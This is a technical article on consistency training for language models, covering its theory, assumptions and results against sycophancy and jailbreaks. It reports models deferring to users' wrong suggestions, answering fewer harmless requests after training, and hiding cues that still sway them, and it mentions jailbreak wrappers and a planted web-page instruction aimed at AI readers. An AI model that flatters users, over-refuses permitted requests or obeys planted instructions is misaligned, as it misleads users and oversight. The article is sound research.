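# Training a model on its own answers with context removed, and how this fails

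## The method and the ideas it comes from

Consistency training is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model to behave similarly on related prompts. In one widely studied form, a developer removes some text from a prompt, records the model's answer, and then trains the same model to give that answer when the text is included. Nobody has to write or grade the answer. The removed text is usually something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a user's guess at the solution or a jailbreak, which is added text, often role-play, that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

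*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, using a multiple-choice question about oil spills and the nutrients available to plants. Without a hint, the model's reasoning is that spills usually reduce nutrients, and it picks A. When the prompt includes a hint towards B, such as "I think the answer is (B)", the model's reasoning is that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients on balance, and it picks B. The second argument is about as coherent as the first and never mentions the hint. The paper's remedy, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), trains the model to give the first answer, including its reasoning, in response to the second prompt. If the training works, the model gives the argument about lost nutrients and picks A even when the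 prompt includes the hint.

A cue is text that pushes a model towards an answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The clean prompt is the prompt without the cue, and the cued prompt is the prompt with it (some papers say "biased" or "wrapped").

| Symbol | Meaning | In the oil-spill case |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | the question, which alone makes up the clean prompt | the question and its options |
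| $c$ | the removable text | "I think the answer is (B)" |
| $p(y \mid x)$ | the teacher: the model as it stood before training, answering the clean prompt | GPT-3.5 without the hint |
| $y$ | the clean answer, sampled from the teacher; also the target | the argument about lost nutrients, ending in A |
| $q(y \mid x, c)$ | the student: the copy in training, answering the cued prompt | GPT-3.5 with the hint |

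### Sampling, fine-tuning and the loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At 1 the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it nearly always picks the most likely token. The same clean prompt can therefore yield A on one run and C on the next, and $p(y \mid x)$ stands for the probability distribution over possible answers $y$ to the prompt $x$.

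Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a target. The training program measures how improbable the model finds the target, then nudges the model's weights so that the target becomes a little more probable. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to the target, added up token by token:

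$$L = -\log q(y \mid x, c) = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the target's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Leaving the reasoning aside, suppose the hint has cut the student's probability for A to 0.2. The loss is then $-\ln 0.2$, or about 1.6. When training has raised the probability to 0.7, the loss is about 0.36. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran et al., 2026) gives BCT's loss in this form, summed over all the cued versions of a question when there are several.

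One sampled answer is a noisy target. Averaged over many samples, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\left[-\log q(y \mid x, c)\right] = H\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\big) + D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

The first part, the entropy, measures how spread out the teacher's answers are, and training the student cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two give every answer the same probability. So if the teacher answers A 70% of the time and B 20% on the clean prompt, the ideal student does the same on the cued prompt. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the cue is true. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) point out in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* that ignoring the cue minimises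 the objectives of BCT and three related methods.

In this formula, whatever the student learns on average comes from the difference between the two prompts. If $c$ were empty, teacher and student would start with the same weights and the same prompt, so the divergence would already be zero and the weights would not change on average.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Training a model on its own outputs long predates chatbots. In self-training, a classifier learns from a small labelled set, labels new examples, and then trains again on the enlarged set. The labels it produces are called pseudo-labels. For example, if a film-review classifier scores an unlabelled review as 97% likely to be positive, the review joins the training data as a positive one, as though a person had labelled it. *Cross-Task Knowledge-Constrained Self Training* (2009) states that the procedure assumes the predictions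 are correct, and notes that the technique was fairly popular in language processing although it had little theory behind it.

Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) explain in their survey *Self-Training* why the classifier normally labels only part of the new data in each round. If it labelled everything at once, the retrained classifier would perform just as the old one did, which is the empty-$c$ problem. The standard solution is to use only predictions above a confidence threshold as pseudo-labels. A low threshold lets in wrong labels. A very high one relies heavily on the classifier's confidence, which may be skewed because the original labelled set was small. Errors can also compound, because a wrong pseudo-label in one round affects the classifier that assigns labels in the next. Consistency training also uses pseudo-labels and shares this weakness, but its new information comes from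 changing the prompt, whereas classical self-training relies on choosing which examples to label.

Deliberately changing an input and specifying what should happen to the answer has a separate history. Lu and colleagues (2018) called it counterfactual data augmentation in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. They took a dictionary of gendered word pairs (he and she, actor and actress), swapped the words throughout a body of text and trained on both versions. For example, they paired "The doctor ran because he is late" with a copy that used "she". The pronoun should still refer to the doctor after the swap, so a model trained on both sentences is less likely to learn to tie the occupation to one sex.

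Mechanical swaps of gendered words go wrong in sentences where the edit makes a difference, though someone had declared that it made none. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, gives the example of "she gave birth" becoming "he gave birth". Maudslay and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, describe a rule that Lu's group added to stop a passage about Elizabeth from calling her a king. Under this rule, the program doesn't change a gendered word that refers to a named person.

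Other edits are meant to change the answer. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the verdict flipped and as little else as possible changed. One worker changed "worst ever" to "wildest ever" and 3 stars out of 10 to 8. A neural classifier trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on other originals but only 55.7% on rewritten ones, not much better than chance. When trained on both kinds, it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on rewrites. The first classifier had evidently relied on words that tended to appear with praise or blame without expressing either, such as the film's genre, and the paired reviews broke that association. Each rewrite took a worker about five minutes. Consistency training avoids most of this work because a single rule, that adding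 a user's guess never changes the right answer, covers a whole class of edits.

Consistency regularisation brought the two strands together by applying harmless edits to examples that have no labels. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trace their own work to it. In text classification, researchers trained models to make the same prediction for an unlabelled passage and an altered copy. In image recognition they trained networks to produce similar internal activations for a picture and, say, a rotated version of it. A photograph of a cat is still a cat at thirty degrees, and one can enforce that without knowing that it shows a cat. (A handwritten 6 at a hundred and eighty degrees is another matter.) Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give the general objective:

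$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\left[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\, f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\right]$$

Here $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two treatments of the same input, $f_\theta$ is whatever the developer compares (answers, probabilities or activations), and $d$ measures how far apart the two results are. The objective alone has a degenerate solution, because a model that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly consistent. BCT avoids this by taking the clean answer from the model as it was before training and keeping it fixed, so that training changes only the answer to the cued input.

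The last source is context distillation, in which the teacher, $p(y \mid x, c)$, sees extra text that the student, $q(y \mid x)$, does not. In BCT, the student sees the extra text instead. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used context distillation to train the effect of a long prompt into a model's weights, so that the prompt no longer took up room. The prompt consisted of fourteen sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, had a model add eight-digit numbers step by step in a scratchpad and then trained it to give the total straight away. They also distinguished the technique from ordinary distillation, in which one model imitates another, because the teacher and student begin with identical weights and differ only in what they see. The same is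 true of BCT, but the reason for trusting the teacher is different. In context distillation the teacher has more information than the student, while in BCT it doesn't see the text that could distract it.

### Why developers want it

The first advantage is that the targets require no human labelling. Chua and colleagues were concerned that when a model's reasoning is long or technical, the people checking it may be unable to verify each step, and a well-constructed argument for the wrong answer can persuade them. If their approval is then used in training, they reward the behaviour they meant to remove. Comparing a model's reasoning in two contexts may be much easier than judging it in one. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that people still choose the clean prompts, design the wrappers and set up filters to keep only the prompts on which the model behaves well.

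The second advantage is that the training targets stay current. The alternative is supervised fine-tuning on a stored file of good answers, which Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue can go stale in two ways. Specification staleness occurs when the developer revises its guidelines but the stored answers still follow the old ones. In a blog post on the same work, they give the example of a developer who wants the model to be more straightforward even when it refuses. Someone would have to regenerate every refusal in a stored file, whereas with consistency training the developer changes how the model answers clean prompts, and the next batch of targets reflects the change. Capability staleness occurs when an older, weaker model wrote the stored answers, so training on them makes a newer model less capable.

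They tested the second kind, with mixed results. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, they trained Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash either on each model's own clean answers or on answers GPT-3.5 had written for the earlier study. Training on the old answers gave worse results for every model, both in resisting users' wrong suggestions and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, except that the smallest model tied on sycophancy. For jailbreaks, the stale answers came from the previous generation of each model, and training on them was not always worse. In one test set, Gemini 2.5 Flash was significantly better at answering harmless requests when trained on its predecessor's answers than with BCT, although stale answers still consistently led to lower MMLU scores.

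Irpan and colleagues suggest that targets from just one model generation earlier may not do much harm, which is plausible. The case against targets several generations old is fairly strong, but there is little evidence against last year's. By their account, the GPT-3.5 answers in the sycophancy comparison were out of date in both quality and the guidelines they followed, so the experiment can't show which caused the harm. The argument about guidelines rests more on how the method works than on experiment. But the method passes faults in the model's behaviour on clean prompts into the new targets as quickly as it passes improvements.

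### The assumption underneath

The method depends on the assumption that the clean answer $y$ is the right answer to the cued prompt $(x, c)$. This holds in an example from Chua and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 correctly answered C to a property-law question about a farmhouse that burned down, but switched to A when the user remarked that A "usually holds". C is a good target there, but BCT would have used the clean answer even if it had been wrong, because no step of the procedure checks whether it is correct. The assumption can fail in four main ways.

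- The removed text was needed. In one of Africa and Mani's training pairs, the clean prompt asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the cued prompt adds that the user will accept significant risk for higher returns. They treat the addition as a biasing cue. A financial adviser might still recommend the savings account, but would hardly reply as though the client had not said it. Even a bare guess from a user is sometimes right, and Gupta and colleagues found that correct cues lost about as much influence in training as wrong ones.
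- The bias is in the question itself. Models asked to pick the better of two texts are often swayed by which comes first. Chua and colleagues point out that they cannot write a clean prompt for this bias, since the options have to come in some order.
- The clean answer was already wrong. Of the targets Gupta and colleagues generated, 45% were correct for Gemma-2-2B-it and 53% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small models. On the remaining questions, the students practised holding to a mistake. The same goes for conduct: as Africa and Mani warn, a model can be consistently sycophantic or consistently deceptive.
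- The right reply would have mentioned the cue. The teacher never saw $c$, so $y$ cannot refer to it, and training towards $y$ makes every reply that opens with "you suggested B" less probable, including the honest ones. A student can then stop mentioning a cue that still sways it. The literature calls such mentions verbalisation, and anyone who relies on a model's stated reasoning to find out what influenced it has an interest in keeping them.

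## Deciding whether the removed text should change the answer

Anyone who trains a model on its clean answers is assuming that the removed text is irrelevant, and that assumption has an exact form. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, as distinct from $y$, the answer the teacher happened to give. Let $P(Y \mid x, c)$ be the probability of each answer for someone who has read both the question and the cue and weighs them properly. The clean answer is a valid target only if

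$$P(Y \mid x, c) = P(Y \mid x)$$

for every cue $c$ that might accompany the question $x$. In statistical terms, $Y$ must be independent of $C$ given $X$, where the capitals stand for quantities that vary from prompt to prompt. The words "given $X$" matter. Across a whole exam, a user who mentions Napoleon is more likely to need an answer from French history, but the question already shows that, so the mention can still meet the condition. A guess from a user who knows some history fails it, because the guess shifts the odds between the options even for someone who has read the question.

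### The cost of ignoring the text

If training succeeds completely, $q(y \mid x, c) = p(y \mid x)$. The student still receives the cue, but its answers no longer vary with it, so it is in effect blind to $c$, and $q(y \mid x)$ describes it fully. To put a price on this blindness, compare the student's log loss (the training loss from before, but measured on the correct answer instead of the target) with that of an ideal reader who uses $P(Y \mid x, c)$. The gap on a single prompt splits in two:

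$$\log\frac{P(Y \mid x, c)}{q(Y \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(Y \mid x, c)}{P(Y \mid x)} + \log\frac{P(Y \mid x)}{q(Y \mid x)}$$

Averaging over questions, cues and correct answers gives

$$\text{extra loss} = I(Y; C \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the cue. It does not depend on the student, so training cannot lower it. The second term falls to zero when the student's probabilities equal $P(Y \mid x)$. The minimum extra log loss for any blind student is therefore $I(Y; C \mid X)$, which is zero exactly when the independence condition holds. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves this result, and *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split. Both papers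 study the reverse arrangement, in which the teacher sees a worked solution and the student does not. The algebra still applies because a student that has learned to ignore some text can predict no better than one that never received it.

The mutual information in this split measures how much is lost by removing text that the answer needed, and the divergence measures how much is lost because the clean answers are poor. A more capable teacher reduces the divergence but doesn't change the mutual information.

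$I(Y; C \mid X)$ measures how much, on average, the cue helps predict the correct answer once the question is known. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains mutual information as the average number of yes-or-no questions that knowing one variable saves when determining the other. Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, use the conditional version to choose which piece of information to collect next, such as a lab test for a patient. They prove that, for an ideal predictor, it equals the expected drop in log loss from seeing one more feature. A developer choosing text to remove wants text for which this drop is small.

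A cue's value as evidence depends on how cues are paired with questions. In the training set that Gupta and colleagues used, 239 of 1,213 cues (about 20%) named the correct answer. A random pick among four options is right 25% of the time, so if the wrong cues were roughly random, the cues carried almost no information and ignoring them was close to optimal. Real users may name the correct answer much more often.

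### A worked example

Suppose a model gives four options, A to D, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and that these are calibrated, meaning that options it rates at 30% turn out correct 30% of the time. A user says the answer is B. Users are right 70% of the time, and when they are wrong they pick one of the three wrong options at random. So if B is correct, the chance of hearing "B" is 0.7, and if it isn't, the chance is 0.1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

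$$P(B \mid \text{user says } B) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.21}{0.28} = 0.75$$

The probability of B should rise from 0.30 to 0.75, and that of A should fall from 0.50 to about 0.18. A student trained perfectly on clean answers keeps them at 0.30 and 0.50, so it always picks A and is right on 50% of such questions. A model that used the guesses would be right on 70%.

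The result depends heavily on how reliable users are:

| Users are right | Belief in B after a user names it | Best answer then | Accuracy if the model uses every guess well | Information in the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.125 | A | 54% | 0.09 bits |
| 25% | 0.30 | A | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.56 | B | 57% | 0.17 bits |
| 70% | 0.75 | B | 70% | 0.53 bits |

A user's guess that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random pick, and one that is right less often is evidence against the option named. The best answer switches from A to B once reliability $r$ satisfies $0.3r > 0.5(1-r)/3$, or about $r > 0.36$. Between 0.25 and 0.36, the guess should raise the model's belief in B without changing its choice, so a developer who looked only at the chosen letter would see no harm in ignoring users. A user who names C, which the model thinks unlikely, has to be right more than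 62.5% of the time before C becomes the best answer. When users are right half the time, they are as accurate as the model alone, and combining the two is still more accurate than either.

Assuming that users' mistakes are random can make their guesses look more informative than they are. If every user who gets the question wrong picks B, the same 70% reliability raises belief in B only to 0.50. Users and models may well tend toward the same wrong answers, and people may ask for help mostly on questions where they are unreliable. Someone with data on users could estimate how reliable they are and how their mistakes are distributed, but a rule of deleting every guess assumes in advance that no guess is informative.

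### Invariance, and edits that should change the answer

It can still be reasonable to ignore text that carries some information, because the text may stop being informative. A model that learned to agree with users who are right 70% of the time would score 70% with them, but only 20% with users who are right 20% of the time. The blind model scores 50% with both groups.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out when such blindness pays. Let $Z$ be a feature that an analyst thinks should not matter, such as the tone of a product review, and let $T(z)$ be the text as it would have read had $Z$ been $z$ and everything else stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

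$$f(T(z)) = f(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

This condition applies to the model's predictions, whereas the independence condition is about the correct answers. A developer can therefore impose this condition even when the independence condition is false.

Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting how many readers will vote a review helpful. Tone and helpfulness can be correlated by accident, for instance because book reviewers are cheerful and book buyers vote generously. But enthusiasm can also lead a reviewer to write a longer and more detailed review, which makes it more helpful. An invariant predictor has to discard the detail along with the tone, because tone influenced it. Veitch and colleagues show that this happens even if the detail is useful in every setting where the predictor might run. They call an association purely spurious when, given $Z$ and the parts of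 the text that $Z$ does not affect, the rest of the text adds no information about the answer. In that case, under some further conditions, the best invariant predictor also has the best worst-case performance.

Their experiments with Amazon reviews show why one might accept some loss of accuracy. They arranged the training data so that positive reviews were usually unhelpful and negative ones helpful, then tested on data where this link was reversed. When the reversal was strong, an ordinary classifier did worse than chance. Classifiers with a suitable penalty for depending on tone did much better, although they lost a little accuracy on data like the training set. The penalty had to match how the data arose. In one dataset, the wrong penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

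An edit can also rightly change the answer. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) calls the resulting pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. The paper starts with a classifier for abusive comments that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. Those two sentences should get the same score, but "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" should get different scores because only the first is a common insult. A model that replaces every identity word with the same placeholder cannot tell the second pair apart.

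Garg and colleagues trained a classifier with a strong penalty for scoring such pairs differently. Among test comments containing identity words, the new classifier missed 83 toxic ones that the original had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals. The new classifier also caught 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, none of which had asymmetric counterfactuals. A standard measure of overall accuracy barely changed, so it did not reveal the problem.

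The researchers had foreseen this danger and applied the penalty only to harmless comments, where a swap seldom changes the right label. Even on toxic comments, though, the average difference in score after a swap still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The model had learned nearly identical internal representations for the identity words and used them in all comments. This was a small classifier of an older kind, but the result is a reason to doubt that careful selection of training pairs will limit a learned indifference to the cases a developer had in mind.

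### Is sycophancy a form of updating?

If a user's guess is evidence, then some of what researchers count as sycophancy is reasonable. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate reasonable updating from sycophancy. They ask a model how likely an outcome is, such as a negotiation ending in agreement, given the evidence alone, the evidence plus an unnamed third party's prediction, or the evidence plus the same prediction from the user. They measure sycophancy by how much more the model's estimate moves for the user than for the third party. They also ask the model for the separate probabilities that go into Bayes' rule and check whether its final belief follows from them. Whether sycophancy made the beliefs less consistent depended on whether the model was already over- or under-reacting to evidence. Removing a user's influence from a model that under-reacts can therefore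 make its beliefs worse.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ask whether deference to users is one case of a general habit of revising answers in response to the prompt. They gave four models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) exam questions that the models answered correctly on their own. Then they added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option and varied its stated source. The models adopted the wrong option far more often when the source was an expert, textbook or lookup tool than when it was the user, and more often for the user than for an unnamed friend or stranger. They also followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When a user and a professor backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually sided with the professor.

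A tendency to please the user could also explain the effect, so the experimenters varied who would read the reply. Some prompts said that the user would see it, and others said that only a private grader would. In both cases, the score depended on accuracy alone. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect either way. The experimenters also used a separate task, in which the best choice depended on who would read the reply, to check that the models had registered the difference.

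They next added questions that the models got wrong unaided, with a user or a credible source endorsing the correct option. When the user endorsed it, Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source did, the rates were 27% and 98%. So the model that looked much less sycophantic was also much harder to correct. This could simply mean that some models change their first answers less readily, so changes within a single model are more informative. Prompts warning against deference to users, along with a technique that shifts a model's internal activations, reduced adoption of both users' and credible sources' suggestions. The two drops had a correlation of 0.87 in the four commercial models and 0.90 in two small open ones.

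Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism in the open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each, they identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported deference to users, then set those weights to zero. Scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. In Llama, the pull of a user's wrong claim, measured in log-odds, fell by about 35%, but the pull of a reliable source's correct claim fell by 53%. The balance was better in Qwen, where the falls were 42% and 25%. The team also searched for weights that support updating on reliable sources, and about a third of these were also deference weights. For comparison, the overlap with the deference weights was 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search on fresh examples, and about 1% when they searched for weights involved in factual recall.

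This is good evidence that the two behaviours are linked, but it doesn't show that they are inseparable. Most of the weights differ, and the Qwen result suggests that an intervention can affect one behaviour more than the other. The correlations don't cover consistency training, which was not among the methods tested, although Gupta and colleagues' finding that correct cues also lose influence suggests a link there too. In most conditions, the "credible" source was only a sentence in the prompt reporting what a professor or textbook said. A careful reader might discount that, so the 27% for Opus 5 isn't clearly a fault. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging an update and don't assume that models compute anything like it.

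### Three questions to ask of any text

Before removing a piece of text, a developer can ask three questions. The first is whether the text is evidence about the answer, meaning that $I(Y; C \mid X)$ is greater than zero. The second is whether the text can be removed, meaning that a clean prompt exists. The third is whether the model answers well without the text, which depends on the size of the divergence term.

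| Text | Is it evidence? | Can one remove it? | Does the model answer well without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's guess | Yes, if users beat chance | Yes, usually one sentence | On questions it already gets right |
| A user's argument | Yes, if it has substance | Yes | Only if it would have thought of the point itself |
| A jailbreak wrapper | Seldom in favour of complying | Yes, if the developer added it | If it refuses the bare request |
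| A patient's sex | For some complaints | Often not cleanly | For some complaints |
| A retrieved document | Usually | Yes | Often not |

A user's guess is the borderline case. Deleting it makes sense when users' guesses are about as accurate as chance, or when the developer wants the model to give an independent second opinion and accepts the loss in accuracy. A medical student checking an answer, for example, may want an independent opinion.

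A user's argument is different because its force doesn't depend on who makes it. If someone points out that a proof divides by zero, the clean answer comes from a model that never saw the objection. But models also respond to text that only has the form of an argument. Shapira and colleagues had users push back after a correct answer, sometimes with an empty reason, such as that "the relevant principle" supported another option. On one set of questions, Qwen gave way 38% of the time to plain pushback and 72% of the time to the empty reason, while Llama gave way 85% and 90% of the time. A developer could reasonably treat empty reasons as cues, but someone has to separate them from real ones, which a rule that deletes everything after "because" can't do.

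The jailbreak wrapper comes closest to meeting the condition if "the answer" means the decision to help or refuse. A role-play about a retired chemist doesn't make instructions for a nerve agent any safer to give out. If "the answer" means the whole reply, the condition fails even for harmless wrappers, because a user who asks for a recipe in the voice of a pirate should get it in that voice.

Whether a patient's sex should change the answer depends on the question. It should rarely affect the advice for a sprained wrist, but it changes the list of likely causes of lower abdominal pain. Veitch and colleagues note that invariance to a protected attribute such as sex or race is equivalent to an existing definition of fairness, and they leave open whether that definition is the right one to aim for. A model that didn't know the sex of a patient with abdominal pain would have to spread its probabilities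 over causes found in men and causes found in women, and training on that answer would teach it to give every patient the same mixture. A patient's sex is also hard to remove from the text, because pronouns, names and medical history can all reveal it.

A retrieved document usually fails on both evidence and clean performance. A system looks up today's exchange rate because the model cannot know it, so a target produced without the document would be an old figure or a guess. But the developer can remove part of a document instead of all of it. If a web page about exchange rates contains a planted sentence telling AI systems to recommend a particular bank, that sentence is not evidence about the rate, so the developer can cut it and leave the rest of the page in the clean prompt.

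## Sampling the clean answers, filtering them and fine-tuning

Once a developer decides which text to remove, the rest of BCT is ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own answers. The full procedure has seven steps.

1. Choose questions that have a usable clean prompt.
2. Put each clean prompt to the current model and save the whole reply, including any reasoning.
3. Insert a cue into each prompt, varying its wording, its position and the option it names.
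4. Filter the pairs. At a minimum, drop replies that broke off or lack a final answer.
5. Mix in general instruction data, meaning everyday requests with ordinary answers, so that the model doesn't lose the ability to handle them.
6. Fine-tune the model to give the saved replies to the cued prompts, usually in a single pass through the data.
7. Fine-tune a second copy, the control, on the same replies and general data but with the clean prompts.

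If a change also appears in the control, it comes from further training on the model's own answers and not from the cues. The control can change a lot, although in theory it should hardly change because its teacher and student see the same prompt. Gupta and colleagues trained a control from Gemma-2-2B-it that reduced following of the trained cue by two thirds as much as BCT did. Their control from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed cues more often than the untrained model. One possible reason is that their loss covered the question as well as the answer. The answers were single letters, so the models were mostly learning to predict the text of exam questions. The general data also came from other models, which gave the control something new to imitate.

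### One trained cue and eight others

Chua and colleagues ran the first BCT experiment on GPT-3.5 with 10,000 pairs, half with step-by-step reasoning and half with only an answer. The only cue in training was a user's suggestion of an answer. They tested the model on new sets of questions, with that cue and with eight biases that were absent from training. To reduce noise, they averaged the results over eight fine-tuning runs.

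Their measure is the biased reasoning rate (BRR). If $b$ is the wrong option that the cue favours, then

$$\text{BRR} = \Pr(\text{model picks } b \mid x, c) - \Pr(\text{original model picks } b \mid x)$$

The second term removes cases where the model would have made that mistake anyway. GPT-3.5 picked $b$ 35.5% of the time when a user suggested it and 12.5% of the time when nobody did, so its BRR was 23%. After BCT, it picked $b$ 15.6% of the time with the suggestion, a BRR of 3%. The control's BRR was 16%. Further training on the model's own answers therefore accounts for about 7 points of the 20-point drop, and including the cues in training accounts for the other 13.

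| What pushes the model towards a wrong answer | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user suggests it (the trained cue) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| An earlier example gives the same question a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black squares mark the right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| The prompt includes an irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
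| The model's own previous turn already contains a wrong answer | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| The examples encourage judging a bet by its outcome | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| The prompt includes an argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| The order of two texts changes which one the model prefers | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained biases | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The last row matters most to a developer, who can't list every cue that users will produce. The average fell by 16 points with BCT and by 5 in the control, so the benefit spreads beyond the trained cue, though very unevenly. Chua and colleagues suspect an argument is harder to resist because the model copies the argument's faulty steps, whereas most other cues simply anchor it on an option. BCT did not improve order effects or the consistency of answers to reworded questions more than the control did.

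Later experiments suggest that BCT's benefit spreads to untrained cues less dependably. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, the trained cue was an argument for a wrong option, and BCT reduced its effect in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. BCT also reduced the average effect of five untrained biases in Llama, but not in gpt-oss-20b, mainly because gpt-oss-20b became more likely to stick to a wrong answer planted in its own previous turn. Gupta and colleagues trained on users' suggestions, as Chua's group had, and found that BCT left Llama's response to untrained cues almost unchanged.

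Training works better when the wording of the user's suggestion varies. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, added a negated form ("I don't think the answer is...") and moved the suggestion around the prompt. This training cut the average BRR on the untrained biases by 37%, compared with 20% when they used a single version of the suggestion. Presumably a model that sees one sentence thousands of times can learn to ignore only that sentence, which helps it less when the wording varies.

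BCT also reduced the share of well-argued biased replies, the errors that are hardest for a human checker to catch. The researchers read replies to MMLU questions without knowing which model had written them, and rated the coherence of each biased argument from 1 to 5. Biased replies rated 4 or 5 made up 27.2% of GPT-3.5's output, 21.9% of the control's and 15.1% of the BCT model's. Nearly half of the fall from GPT-3.5 to the BCT model therefore came from further training alone, and the gap between the control and the BCT model is only slightly larger than the margin of error.

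The targets don't have to contain reasoning. When nearly all the training examples were bare answers, and only those examples included cues, BCT still cut the BRR of the model's step-by-step replies by 30% on biases it hadn't been trained on. Developers can therefore use bare answers if long targets are too expensive to generate. The result also suggests that similar mechanisms produce biased answers with and without reasoning.

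### When every target is a refusal

Irpan and colleagues applied BCT to four of Google's open Gemma models and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model, with its reasoning mode turned off. They first tested sycophancy, measuring the share of questions on which a model resisted a user's wrong suggestion. This share rose by about 10 to 13 points in each Gemma model and from 86.0% to 89.2% in Gemini. Accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions stayed about the same or rose slightly in the Gemma models and fell from 90.3% to 89.1% in Gemini.

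For jailbreaks, they started with harmful requests and wrapped versions of the same requests. They kept an item only if the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 items, depending on the model. This filter ensures that the target is worth copying and that the student has something to correct. If the model already refuses both requests, the pair teaches the student almost nothing.

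The researchers compared BCT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. The good answer $y^+$ was the model's reply to the clean prompt, and the bad answer $y^-$ was its reply to the cued one. In the notation used so far, the standard DPO loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{q(y^+ \mid x, c)}{p(y^+ \mid x, c)} - \log\frac{q(y^- \mid x, c)}{p(y^- \mid x, c)}\right]\right)$$

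Here $p(\cdot \mid x, c)$ is the original model reading the cued prompt, $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss ties the student to the original model. The loss falls when the student raises the probability of $y^+$ relative to $y^-$, with each measured against its probability under the original model. BCT uses only $y^+$.

The next table shows how often attacks succeeded on harmful requests from ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and how often each model answered harmless requests from XSTest and WildJailbreak that look harmful.

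| Model and training | ClearHarm attacks that succeed | WildguardTest attacks that succeed | XSTest requests answered | WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| with BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| with DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| with an older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
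| with BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| with DPO | 5.6% | 14.1% | 86.0% | 76.2% |
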